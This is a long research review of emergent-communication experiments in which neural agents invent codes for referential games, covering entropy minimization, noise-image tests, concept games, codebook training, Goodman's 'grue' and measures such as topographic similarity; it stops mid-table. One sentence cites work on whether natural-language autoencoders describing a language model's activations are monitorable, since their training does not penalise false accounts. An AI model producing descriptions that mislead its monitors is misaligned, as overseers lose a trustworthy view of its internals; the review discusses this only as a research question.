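A receiver that already has both pictures needs only one bit of information to tell which is the target. Naming one of 463 equally common concepts takes about 8.9 bits, far more than the receiver needs. Lazaridou and Baroni later suggested that the agents could win with two symbols by comparing the average brightness of patches in the two pictures. They called such a code "too human", because people also tend to put no more effort into communication than a task requires.

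Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, tested whether training really favours messages with the least information that wins. Their argument starts from a chain of inequalities for agents that respond the same way every time to the same input:

H(sender's input) ≥ H(message) ≥ H(message | receiver's input) ≥ H(receiver's answer | receiver's input)

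H is entropy, as before. A message computed from the sender's input can't be more varied than that input. Knowing the receiver's input can't add uncertainty about the message. Once that input is fixed, the receiver's answer depends only on the message, so it can't be more varied than the message. A successful pair almost always gets the answer right, so the last term is the information the receiver was missing. A pair can play perfectly with message entropy anywhere between this minimum and the entropy of the sender's input.

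In their first game, the sender saw an eight-bit number and the receiver saw some of its bits and had to recover the rest. If the receiver already had five bits, a successful message could carry anything from three bits to eight. Among successful runs, message entropy stayed close to the minimum and rose steadily as they hid more bits from the receiver, although the sender always saw all eight. A second game used pictures of two handwritten digits, with the number of classes ranging from two to 100. Here too, the messages tended to carry little more than the class.

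When a sender's messages started out with more information than necessary, the excess disappeared during training, which suggests that training does not end near the minimum just because richer codes are hard to find. Kharitonov and colleagues attributed this loss partly to the difficulty of keeping two agents coordinated on a complicated code. The effect was stronger when the training method treated symbols as more sharply discrete. It vanished when the receiver could see the entire number. The messages then carried unnecessary information, and shuffling them did not change the receiver's answers.

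This supports the explanation as a tendency, with exceptions. The informed sender used up to 58 symbols when two would have been enough, and Lazaridou and colleagues' analysis indicated that these were not just synonyms. In the 64-symbol version of Kottur and colleagues' game, the answering agent identified the whole object, which takes six bits, although the two requested attributes take only four. Sending only the requested attributes would have saved little overall, since the request itself takes about 1.6 bits. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), which generated a wide variety of languages by varying the training settings, found a correlation of 0.57 between message entropy and task success in one of its searches, but does not describe this as strict minimization.

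A limit on how much information agents send also doesn't determine what the information is about. One bit can mean "the brighter picture" or "the one that looks more like an animal", and the agents win with either meaning if the receiver interprets it correctly. A tendency to send as little information as the game requires explains why agents don't need 463 names, but not why they would prefer brightness to a human category.

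### What later experiments confirmed

The noise test shows that the agents can succeed with low-level cues, but not that they rely on those cues when they have photographs. A person could also describe two patches of television static, perhaps by saying that one is darker at the top, but it wouldn't follow that they identify dogs by dark patches.

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) measured both whether agents could communicate about noise images and whether their symbols were associated with the categories of photographs. The sender saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver chose among 128 pictures, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. The agents learned to process images from scratch instead of starting from a trained network. When the two agents shared a visual network, they picked the right noise image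 84.7% of the time, and their symbols had no statistically significant association with the photograph categories. When each agent had its own visual network, accuracy on noise was 43.4%, still far above chance, but the symbols were associated with the categories. Success on noise is therefore a warning sign, but it does not rule out symbols that carry information about what a photograph shows. When Dessì and colleagues altered the photographs separately for each agent during training, success on noise fell to chance.

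Some of Dessì and colleagues' agents communicated about noise even though their sender, unlike the original one, did not see both pictures. This also answers the objection that the original sender could simply describe the difference between the pictures. Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same with a more recent vision network, DinoV2, and two pictures from the same category in each game. Kouwenhoven (2025) gives a fuller account of the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Collaborative meaning-making*, and stresses that the speaker never saw the distractor. Comparing pictures is thus one way for agents to develop a code that works on noise, but they can also develop one without it.

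Kouwenhoven and colleagues also reproduced the drift away from the input. In all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length that they tried, the agents' representations became more like each other and less like the input as training went on. The same happened when they replaced DinoV2 with two other vision networks, ResNet and CLIP. The original result was therefore probably not specific to VGG or to the 100-symbol vocabulary, although the standard of comparison was still a network each time. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) applies representational similarity analysis to agents with different visual networks, comparing distances between images with distances between the captions that the agents exchange.

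Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that topographic similarity correlated with the agreement between the two agents (0.84), which is a further problem for anyone who relies on the measure. They suggest that structured messages make it easier for a receiver to match the sender's representations. If so, a difference in topographic similarity after a change to the game may partly reflect how closely the agents have aligned. The correlation does not establish whether topographic similarity drives agreement or the reverse.

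They then tried to stop the drift with a penalty that training minimizes along with the usual loss:

penalty = (1 − agreement of sender and receiver) + (1 − agreement of sender and input) + (1 − agreement of receiver and input)

The penalty worked in that all three agreements stayed high and topographic similarity rose. But the agents still communicated about noise at better than chance, so success on noise and drift from the input are separate findings. The penalty also didn't help with Winoground, a set of picture pairs that differ in how the same things are related, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Staying close to a good visual representation did not give the agents a way to express these relations.

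Agents trained on photographs do not always develop a code that also works on noise. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) trained agents built on seven different vision networks to pick a target from 64 photographs, and every pair performed at chance on noise. Their agents exchanged lists of 64 continuous numbers instead of discrete symbols, so the result may not carry over directly to the earlier games.

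Failure on noise does not show that a code contains human concepts either. To find out what the messages carried, Mahaut and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each message as a combination of a few features from a large set. The photographs closest to one feature showed black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, and a researcher who saw only these could reasonably have labelled the feature "black dog". But when the team looked for the same feature in messages about photographs of places, they found people in black clothes or killer whales in front of snow, tablecloths and pale floors, and no dogs. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that such features may combine simpler properties, such as the colours of foreground and background.

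## The view that human attributes appear when the task calls for them

Some researchers accept the evidence for private codes but attribute them to the design of the games. When the receiver sees the sender's exact picture next to a few unrelated ones, it can find the target by almost any difference, so the agents have no particular reason to communicate colour or kind of animal. On this view, agents will convey a category once the reward depends on it. Mu and Goodman give two reasons why the usual game doesn't lead to this. A single picture contains many accidental patterns that identify it, and a game about one object never requires agents to communicate general lessons, as people do when they tell each other to avoid all lions.

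*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes a similar argument about networks that describe a language model's internal activations in English. Their training rewards a description for letting a second network rebuild the activation, but not for ruling out a false account.

### Describing a set instead of an object

With a single target, even a successful message is ambiguous. If the target is a blue circle, the message might mean "blue", "circle", "blue circle" or that particular picture. To reduce this ambiguity, Mu and Goodman give the sender several targets at once, such as a blue circle, a blue square and a blue triangle, which have little in common except their color.

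They compared three games. In the reference game, all the targets are copies of one picture. In the set-reference game, the targets are different pictures that fit one concept, and both agents see the same pictures. In the concept game, the receiver sees different examples from the sender. The receiver judges each picture on its own, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The sender's network computes a vector for each picture, averages the target and distractor vectors separately, and generates its message from the two averages. Averaging itself tends to remove the details of individual pictures.

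One dataset consisted of coloured shapes, with 312 concepts that included single properties ("red"), negations ("not grey") and pairs ("red and triangle", "blue or rectangle"). The other consisted of bird photographs, with each species as a concept. The table gives accuracy, the uncertainty about the message once the concept is known, and adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when messages and concepts correspond perfectly.

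| Pictures | Game | Accuracy, familiar concepts | Accuracy, new concepts | Uncertainty about message | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reference | 97% | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| Shapes | Set reference | 92% | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Shapes | Concept | 88% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| Birds | Reference | 93% | 89% | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Birds | Set reference | 89% | 78% | 5.2 | 0.17 |
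| Birds | Concept | 88% | 73% | 4.1 | 0.26 |

The harder games made the languages more consistent and the agents less accurate. For shapes, Mu and Goodman found that a receiver trained on the true descriptions of the concepts scored 99.8%, so the receiver was not what limited accuracy. For birds, a receiver trained on human captions scored only 79% on familiar species and 71% on new ones, so the agents did at least as well with their own languages as the receiver did with English.

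Moving agents between games gives better evidence about what the messages carry. Agents trained on the reference game with shapes scored 56% in the set-reference game and 50% in the concept game, which is chance. Agents trained on the set-reference game scored 90% in the concept game without further training. These agents had always shared the same pictures during training, so they could have relied on accidental details, but then they would have failed when the pictures differed. With birds, the same change of game lowered accuracy more, from 84% to 75%.

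These results support the claim that the agents had a consistent message for each concept more strongly than the claim that each symbol stands for one attribute. In one concept-game language, the usual message for "green and triangle" reused symbols from the message for "green" but none from the message for "triangle". Mu and Goodman also trained a network to build messages for combinations out of the messages for their parts. Receivers in the concept game scored 70% with its messages for combinations it had not seen, compared with 84% with the sender's own messages and 56% with the sender's message about the most similar concept. The languages therefore had some reusable structure, though often not the kind a person would recognize.

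The agents also did not always learn to use an attribute that the task required. In the set-reference and concept games with shapes, they easily got stuck at about 83% accuracy by using colour and ignoring shape. To get past this, Mu and Goodman made the sender choose its symbols partly at random, which encouraged it to explore.

### Changing which attributes matter

A sender that sees only its target usually does best by describing it fully. In *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, Ohmer, Duda and Bruni removed that incentive by telling the sender which attributes were relevant. The sender received an object, such as a red filled circle, and a list of ones and zeros marking each attribute as relevant or irrelevant. If only shape was relevant, the receiver's target could be any circle, perhaps a blue dotted one, so mentioning red would not help. Each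 distractor matched the target on all the relevant attributes but one, so omitting any relevant attribute could lead the receiver to choose the wrong object.

With four attributes of eight values each, the agents were right 94% of the time when a value that had always mattered in training became irrelevant, although guessing would have succeeded less than 10% of the time. For more general concepts, they sent shorter messages or repeated symbols. They also developed one to three symbols that appeared more often when more attributes were irrelevant. These symbols seem to have meant something like "of any kind". The game did not require such a word, since the agents had more than enough distinct messages to do without it.

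When Ohmer and colleagues drew distractors from all levels of generality, the agents still succeeded but were more likely to mention irrelevant attributes. This fits the view that agents convey what the task rewards. However, the inputs were already lists of attribute values, so the sender never had to discover that colour and shape were separate properties. The messages were still far from using one symbol per attribute, with bag-of-symbols disentanglement averaging only 0.41 and positional disentanglement 0.12.

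### Giving each agent a different version of the picture

Both of these remedies need someone to sort the pictures or mark the relevant attributes. Dessì and colleagues avoided labels by randomly altering the picture separately for each agent. They borrowed this technique from research on training vision networks without labels. They cropped and enlarged each picture, shifted its colours and sometimes blurred it. A code based on exact pixel values then becomes unreliable because the sender's pixels differ from the receiver's, but a dog in the picture usually remains recognizable.

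The alterations ended the agents' success on noise, but they also lowered accuracy on photographs. For agents with separate vision networks, accuracy fell from 91% to 82% on familiar categories and from 91% to 72% on unfamiliar ones. However, the features learned by the sender's vision network became far more useful for classification. A simple classifier using them sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 59% accuracy, compared with less than 5% when the agents trained without alterations.

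The evidence from the symbols themselves is less striking. Normalized mutual information between symbols and categories, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose from 0.50 to 0.58. The test set had only about 50 photographs per category and the sender had 2,048 symbols, so assigning symbols at random and equally often would score about 0.51. Uneven use of the symbols lowers that baseline, and a shuffling test confirmed that both scores were above chance. Still, a score of 0.58 does not mean that the symbols captured over half of the category information. A second measure, which gives the average closeness of categories that share a symbol, based on a hierarchy of word meanings, rose from 0.08 to 0.18. That is as high as Dessì and colleagues obtained by explicitly clustering the features of a standard vision network.

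Some of the most frequent symbols were easy to describe, although they matched no single English word and were not on the list of categories. One covered birds on branches, another dogs indoors, and another things that glow in the dark. The choice of alterations also influences which patterns the agents learn. Random colour shifts discourage pixel codes, but they also make colour, an ordinary human attribute, less useful to the agents.

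Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, examined how much of a code's apparent meaning comes from the vision network and how much from the game. The receiver ranked 128 small photographs from ten classes by how well they fitted the message, and the researchers calculated the average rank of the photographs from the target's class. This average would be about 7 if the message fully conveyed the class, and about 60 if it were an arbitrary identification code, which they call a hash.

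| Vision network | Same picture: target found | Same picture: average rank | Altered separately: target found | Altered separately: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on labelled photographs | 90% | 46 | 48% | 38 |
| Random and never trained | 93% | 52 | 42% | 48 |
| Learned during the game | 94% | 57 | 72% | 42 |

When the agents learned to see only by playing the game and were shown the same picture, their code was close to a hash. Altering each agent's picture separately brought the code closer to the class, roughly as close as with a network trained on human labels and unaltered pictures. The best average rank was 37, a little under halfway from 60 to 7, and came from adding a second task in which the sender also had to work out how far its picture had been rotated.

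The messages in that last experiment must have carried a good deal of information besides the class, because the target was among the receiver's top five choices 92% of the time, compared with the 36% expected if messages gave only the class. Mihai and Hare could not determine whether this extra information consisted of attributes such as colour or of a hash robust enough to survive the alterations. They called for images with much finer labels to settle the question.

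### Learning single words before phrases

The closest match with human attributes comes from "Composition through Decomposition" (CTD), which Carmeli and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025 and posted in its current form in January 2026. They argue that agents need to learn words for single concepts before they can combine them, so they split training into two steps.

In the first step, Decompose, the sender sees 20 targets that share exactly one concept, such as blue, and sends one word. In the second, Compose, the targets share several concepts, such as blue and triangle, and the sender sends one word for each concept. In both steps the receiver must find one target among 20 distractors, so guessing succeeds about 5% of the time. The combinations in the final test never occur in training.

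The words come from a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors that the agents adjust during training. To produce a message, the sender does the following:

1. It turns each target into a vector and averages the vectors.
2. It compares the average with every vector in the codebook.
3. It sends the closest one, or the closest few if the message has several words. Their order carries no meaning.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

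loss = task loss + codebook loss

codebook loss = ‖sg[z] − w‖² + ‖z − sg[w]‖²

The task loss is the usual loss of a discrimination game. In the codebook loss, *z* is the sender's vector and *w* is the closest word. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", makes the training algorithm treat the expression in its brackets as fixed. The two terms therefore have the same value, but the first moves the word towards the sender's vector, and the second moves the sender's vector towards the word. The receiver's error signal passes back through the choice of word as if the sender had sent *z* itself.

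Together these losses encourage the sender's vectors to cluster around a limited number of points. The target sets influence what those points represent. If 20 targets are all blue but differ in everything else, a word for blue will help the receiver, while a word for one target's other features usually won't.

Carmeli and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. One consists of synthetic objects, which are lists of five attributes, each with ten possible values. Another consists of images of shapes that vary in colour, shape and position. The other three contain pairs of handwritten digits, photographs of everyday objects, and QR codes that hold the same descriptions as the synthetic objects. Each cell in the table gives accuracy followed by concept best matching, a score for how well words pair one to one with human concepts.

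| Data | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects | 0.25 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Shape images | 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Photographs | 0.63 / 0.58 | – | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| QR codes | 0.98 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.17 |

For the first three datasets, the most impressive results are in the middle column. The agents there had practised only single concepts, yet they could immediately describe combinations by putting the words together. They made no errors on synthetic objects.

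The number of targets in the first step mattered greatly. On synthetic objects, two targets were enough to produce most of the structure, but with one target the match between words and concepts became nearly random. This is expected, because a single object has five attributes, the sender has one word, and nothing in the game indicates which attribute to name.

The codebook was also necessary. Carmeli and colleagues gave the same tasks to agents that used the Gumbel-softmax trick instead. On synthetic objects, these agents reached 99% accuracy with a matching score of 0.23 when trained only on combinations. Adding the first step reduced their accuracy to 74% and left the matching score nearly unchanged at 0.25. The target sets called for human attributes as strongly as before, so the task alone was not enough to make these agents encode them.

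Photographs gave weaker results. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this partly to the first step using photographs of one object and the second using photographs of two or three. When the sender described one photograph instead of 20 in the second step, the agents won more often, but their code matched human concepts less closely. Accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.92, while concept best matching fell from 0.64 to 0.36.

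### How much the designers supply

The main objection to these experiments is that the designers put the human attributes into the game. In the first step of Composition through Decomposition, someone must assemble every target set so that its members share exactly one concept from the human list. The codebook has as many words as the list has concepts (50 for the synthetic objects and 17 for the shape images), and each message has as many words as the description has concepts. Mu and Goodman likewise gave their agents 14 symbols for the shapes, because their descriptions used five shapes, six colours and the words "and", "or" and "not".

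Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a foundational set of concepts that structures the data in the first step. They describe the choice of target sets as supervision by an "Oracle", which "directs the network in extracting concepts of interest to the Oracle".

The size of the codebook seems to matter less than the target sets. Carmeli and colleagues repeated the first step on handwritten digits with more words than the ten digits required. With a codebook that keeps reviving words the sender neglects, accuracy stayed at 100% with 15 words, but concept best matching fell to 0.84, and with 20 words it fell to 0.67. The score fell because several words now stood for the same digit, though no word stood for two digits. With a plain codebook of 20 words, the agents used exactly ten and scored 1.00, but with 15 words they used only four and accuracy fell to 34%. Extra words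 can therefore produce synonyms or unstable training, but they didn't lead the successful agents to divide up the digits differently.

If all descriptions contain the same number of concepts, a designer may also be able to find the right message length from accuracy alone, without a human list of concepts. With the codebook, accuracy rose as messages grew longer, peaked when their length equalled the number of concepts in the description, and then declined.

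The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the target sets. Mu and Goodman's agents learned to convey "blue or rectangle" as well as "blue", and Kuciński and colleagues obtained one symbol per label even when the labels were scrambled mixtures of colour and shape. Agents can apparently learn many kinds of concept from a suitable game, whether or not people have a word for them. This supports the claim that agents convey what the task asks for, but it gives no reason to think they would arrive at colour and shape if nobody had built the game around those attributes.

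The QR codes do not display the attributes separately. A code can contain the word "ceramic", but no part of it looks ceramic. Agents trained only on full descriptions picked the right code 98% of the time, but their matching score was only 0.17, which Carmeli and colleagues regard as close to random. In one of their examples, two descriptions differed only in whether the object was ceramic or leather, yet the two messages had no words in common. Still, each description had its own nearly consistent message, so someone with enough examples could have recovered the attributes.

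Agents could still learn human concepts from QR codes. In a variant of the game where the sender also saw distractors, agents that practised single concepts on QR codes reached 93% accuracy and a matching score of 0.89. In the main version, the words from the first step gave 48% accuracy and a matching score of 0.52 on full descriptions. Further training on those descriptions raised accuracy to 95% but reduced the matching score to 0.17, as the agents replaced the human vocabulary they had partly acquired with one that worked better.

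The second step was again an easy game because a full description picks out exactly one QR code. The sender's 20 targets were therefore identical copies, and any reliable label for that image would work. The same was true of the synthetic objects, but with those the agents kept their words for human-defined attributes. The two datasets contain the same descriptions but present them differently. The synthetic objects list each attribute separately, which makes a word for each one easy to use, while QR codes scramble the attributes together. In this comparison, the agents kept the human vocabulary only when the input already separated the human-defined attributes.

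Carmeli and colleagues suggest a next experiment in which the sender finds similar images itself, without an Oracle. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) also look for structure without relying on hand-picked target sets. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* combines a discrete channel with iterated learning, in which each learner becomes the teacher of the next, to imitate the pressures that shaped human language.

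## The view that a human list of attributes is the wrong yardstick

A language may match a list of attributes badly because the list is the wrong one. Vanderplaetse (2025), in *Emergent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, observes that topographic similarity can be low because the agents rely on properties of the input that the researcher never considered. For example, a researcher who scores messages against colour and shape will find little structure in a language about brightness and position, even if that language is orderly.

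The cautious form of this view, that a language can score poorly against a human list of attributes and still convey them, is hard to dispute. The match code has a topographic similarity of −0.5, yet its messages fully convey colour and shape. The bolder form is that agents trained on rich inputs develop messages with stable content that no prepared list includes. This claim requires evidence of that content, because a language with no structure would match the list just as badly.

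### Grue and gavagai

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic argument that data alone do not determine which categories to use. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement implies that the remaining emeralds are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

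Whether a colour word's definition has to mention a time depends on which words the speaker starts with. If "bleen" means blue before the time used to define "grue" and green otherwise, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention that time to define "green". The mention of a time therefore doesn't show that "grue" is artificial. The match code has the same symmetry, since either "match" or colour can be the derived property. Goodman argued that people favour "green" because they have a long record of using it in predictions. Agents that start from random weights have no such record, except where they use a vision network trained on human labels.

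W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) describes a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but also "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and pointing can't settle it because anyone who points at a rabbit points at all three. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the word for "same", and changing that translation can make a different translation of "gavagai" fit the answers. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. A researcher who scores a learned language against a list of human attributes faces the same problem and also assumes that every symbol translates into an entry on the list.

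The case against human lists can rest on a weaker conclusion than Quine's. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always occur together, but an experimenter can make pictures that separate colour from brightness. Goodman's argument removes the presumption that agents use familiar categories, but it is no reason to think that they use strange ones.

### One set of messages, two descriptions of the pictures

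In the 2024 conference paper *Influence of image encoders and image features transformations in emergent communication*, Vanderplaetse, Dupont and Siebert measured how much a score depends on how the input is described. Their agents played a discrimination game with drawings of two shapes. The attributes were the two shapes (each a filled or empty square, a filled or empty circle, or a cross) and one of four spatial relations between them, giving 100 combinations. The receiver chose among 20 pictures, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

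They calculated topographic similarity twice for the same messages, first measuring the distance between two pictures by the number of attributes that differed, and then by comparing the features that the agents' vision network computed. They also varied how the agents processed these features. "Averaged" agents took the mean of each feature over the whole picture, which loses much of the information about where things are. "Flattened" agents kept the features for each location. A third group also used flattened features, but started with special weights that passed each feature to its own neuron.

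| Vision network | Features | Accuracy | Similarity using attributes | Similarity using image features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Averaged | 19% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18 | Flattened | 34% | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-18 | Flattened, special weights | 62% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | Averaged | 54% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Flattened | 31% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Flattened, special weights | 61% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

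The last two languages show almost no structure when measured against the attributes, but about as much as the rest when measured against the other description. A likely reason is that the dataset places and rotates the shapes at random, and the attribute list omits their position. Flattened features preserve position, so the messages may partly describe it.

The image features are not a neutral standard either. They come from the agents' own vision network, and even an untrained sender may give similar inputs similar messages. The higher scores suggest that the messages vary systematically with something in the sender's input, but not that the sender developed a vocabulary for it.

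### Adding derived attributes to the list

A researcher who suspects that the list is too short can lengthen it. Vanderplaetse and colleagues did this with the same kind of drawings in their later work on hyperattributes, the properties they compute from the basic attributes. They added five: whether the first shape is filled, whether the second is, whether both are, whether both are empty, and whether the shapes line up horizontally or vertically rather than diagonally. Their algorithm then looks for rules in four steps:

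1. Choose an attribute or hyperattribute and group the messages by its value.
2. Within each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. Where several positions vary together, record their symbols as a combination.
4. Discard any position that has the same symbol in every group, since it can't distinguish one value from another.

If the list contains only colour and shape, this method would find that the second symbol of the match code gives the shape, but it would find nothing about the first symbol. Red objects have the messages 00 and 11, which differ in both positions. If someone adds "the indices agree" as a hyperattribute, the method finds the rule for the first symbol, because the objects with that property have the messages 00 and 01, which both start with 0.

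Vanderplaetse and colleagues give detailed results for senders with averaged features. These senders used ten-symbol messages in which seven symbols never changed. The table gives the rules for the other three, with a dash where a rule leaves the symbol open.

| Shapes in the picture | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filled squares | – | – | 10 |
| Two filled circles | – | 10 | 10 |
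| One filled square and one filled circle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Empty squares or crosses | 12 | 10 | – |
| Two empty circles | 12 | – | – |

The third row is their best argument for hyperattributes. Its message conveys that both shapes are filled but not which shape is which, and a list with only the first shape, the second shape and the relation between them has no entry for that.

But the rules are less informative than they look, because they only let us predict symbols from pictures. Every message about two filled circles has a 10 in each of the last two positions, but a message that ends that way may be about something else. The rule for two filled circles also leaves the first symbol open, so it allows senders to use 10-10-10 for them too.

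The algorithm found no rule for the spatial relation, and Vanderplaetse and colleagues conclude that no message conveys it. However, a strict test for constant symbols would miss a relation that senders express only as a tendency, or only by combining symbols as the match code does. If the messages do omit the relation, averaging the features may be the reason, since it removes much of the information a sender would need to tell "top" from "right".

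They wrongly state that the hyperattribute "both empty" is always true when "both filled" is false, and use this redundancy to explain why some values are missing from their results. But one shape can be filled and the other empty, as in their sample picture of a filled circle and a cross. Two of the five shapes are filled, so of the 25 ordered pairs, 4 have both filled, 9 have both empty and 12 are mixed. "Both empty" is therefore false in 12 of the 21 pairs where "both filled" is false, and the missing values need another explanation.

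These agents also communicated poorly, choosing the right picture 23.5% of the time, compared with 36% for flattened features and 27% for flattened features with special weights. The paper on hyperattributes doesn't state how many candidates the receiver had. If there were 20, as in 2024, guessing would give 5%, and a language with only five messages could reach 25%. A language that small would likely group several kinds of picture under one message. The senders may have grouped them by a useful abstraction or simply failed to separate them.

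### Attributes that share a symbol

A more disciplined way to change the list is to merge existing entries, as human languages often do. The Spanish ending "-amos" conveys first person, plural and present tense together, and no part of it stands for any one of them. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) looked for this kind of merging, called fusion, in neural agents.

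Their agents played a reconstruction game with one large attribute, which corresponds to the root of a verb, and smaller ones, which correspond to properties such as tense and person. In one version the attributes had 42, 2 and 3 values. The agents had only eight characters, far fewer than the number of roots, so they had to build meaningful units out of meaningless characters, as people build words out of sounds. To detect fusion, Gilberti and colleagues merged each pair of attributes in turn and recalculated topographic similarity:

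fusion gain = highest topographic similarity with one pair of attributes merged − ordinary topographic similarity

This should produce a negative gain for a code that expresses each attribute separately. The gain was −0.24 for a handwritten code of that kind and 0.18 for a handwritten code that fused attributes. Random codes neither gained nor lost.

The trained agents fell between these extremes. With three attributes of 16 values each, the average gain was −0.04. With attributes of 42, 2 and 3 values it was close to zero, and with one attribute of 42 values and three of two values it was 0.04. In six of the eight languages of the 42, 2 and 3 version, the pair that fused best was the two small attributes, much as human languages more readily fuse tense with person than either with the verb itself. ("Went", which fuses "go" with the past tense, is a rare exception.)

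Gilberti and colleagues suggest that agents merge attributes where doing so adds the fewest symbols. Expressing all three attributes separately takes 42 + 2 + 3 = 47 symbols. Merging the two small attributes raises the total only to 42 + 6 = 48, while merging the root with the two-valued attribute would raise it to 84 + 3 = 87. The training procedure may also have contributed. The root counted for 90% of the accuracy that the agents were trained to maximize, so they had much less reason to express the small attributes clearly.

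Fusion also leaves most of the mismatch unexplained. Even in the version where merging helped most, it raised topographic similarity only from about 0.09 to 0.13.

The study's results on human languages are stronger evidence against the usual measures. Gilberti and colleagues applied two methods that split messages into units of consecutive characters to samples of Spanish and Arabic verb forms. In up to 76% of the Spanish samples, at least one method found units that matched attributes better than single characters did, but the figure for Arabic was at most 8%. Arabic puts vowels between the consonants of a root, so the characters in a unit are not consecutive. Arabic verbs still convey person and tense, and a measure that misses this could also miss it in an emergent language.

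### Invented attributes can fit any code

If a researcher can add attributes freely, finding a good match is no longer an achievement. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 kinds of drawing into two groups, and each is a possible yes-or-no attribute. One of these attributes will always fit the sender's use of a symbol perfectly, even if it is only the attribute of being a drawing for which the sender uses that symbol. In the world of four objects, all 24 one-to-one codes would get a perfect score if each could have its own list of attributes. Goodman's argument therefore casts as much doubt on a good match with an invented list as on a poor match with a familiar one.

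Gilberti and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. They tested whether splitting messages into longer units improved bag-of-symbols disentanglement, and reported the new score divided by the old one. One of their methods was byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring characters. With this method, the ratio averaged 8.3 for random codes and 7.8 for a code with perfectly regular units. When they let the method join characters for as long as it could, random codes averaged 19.5 and the regular code 0.75. Some strings in a random code will predict an attribute slightly by luck, and a slight improvement on a score near zero gives a large ratio. They advise against putting much weight on the size of the ratio.

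One safeguard is to test the proposed meanings by using them to communicate. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* introduced an algorithm that extracts small units and their meanings from pairs of messages and descriptions. In one of the paper's languages, the string "3, 6" goes with "not grey" and "6, 12, 6, 12" with "green or yellow". In *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, Boldt and Mortensen (2026) turned such pairings of strings and meanings into phrasebooks. They built simple rule-following agents that used a phrasebook to speak and interpret the language, and had them play with the neural agents. The phrasebooks worked, and removing parts of the method showed that the languages used both repetition and the order of units to convey meaning.

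An arbitrary list would be unlikely to pass this test, because the neural agents have to respond correctly to messages that someone else composed. The strength of the association between each phrasebook unit and its meaning also predicted success better than topographic similarity did. But the phrasebook's meanings come from descriptions that people supplied with the messages. An entry can combine "not" and "grey" only if the descriptions contain both, so the method can find new groupings of human concepts but not a property that the descriptions omit.

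### Accurate messages about photographs

A list of attributes could omit far more of what a photograph contains. Vanderplaetse and colleagues also trained agents on about 48,000 cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects such as plates and wheels, and tested them on nearly 17,000 others. Human annotators had described the photographs with 96 values, which the researchers sorted into 18 attributes, including age, colour and position. The agents chose the right photograph 94% to 95% of the time, depending on how they processed the features. The topographic similarity between their messages and the attributes was 0.002 or less.

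High accuracy with no visible link to the attributes could mean that the messages are full of unlisted content or that they are arbitrary identification codes. Vanderplaetse and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation. For one sender, their algorithm produced rules that each used a combination of positions to mark a single value, such as "skateboarding" for the attribute "activity". They describe the language as holistic, with each message standing for one concept.

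We can't tell how much information the messages contained, because the paper doesn't give the number of candidates for the photographs either. With two candidates, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a crude comparison of brightness might do well. With 20, guessing would be right 5% of the time, and a sender that conveyed only one concept from the list would often leave the receiver with several photographs that fit. Without the number of candidates, the 95% can't be compared with the 23.5% for the drawings and isn't evidence of rich content.

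### Rebuilding the picture from the message

Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, avoid lists altogether and compare messages with the pictures themselves. They call the property they want to measure visual reflection, meaning that a decoder other than the original receiver can recover what the picture looked like. The method has four steps:

1. Train a sender and a receiver on photographs of everyday scenes. The sender describes each one with eight symbols from a vocabulary of 256, and the receiver picks it out of 128.
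2. Take Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from English text, and train it further on pairs of photographs and messages until it can generate pictures from messages.
3. Give it messages about 5,000 photographs that were not in the training data.
4. Compare each generated picture with the original by the cosine similarity of the vectors that a vision network computes for them.

score = average over photographs of similarity(original, picture generated from its message)

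For comparison, they gave the generator human captions, random symbols, or the same symbols every time. They measured similarity with three vision networks.

| Input to the generator | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
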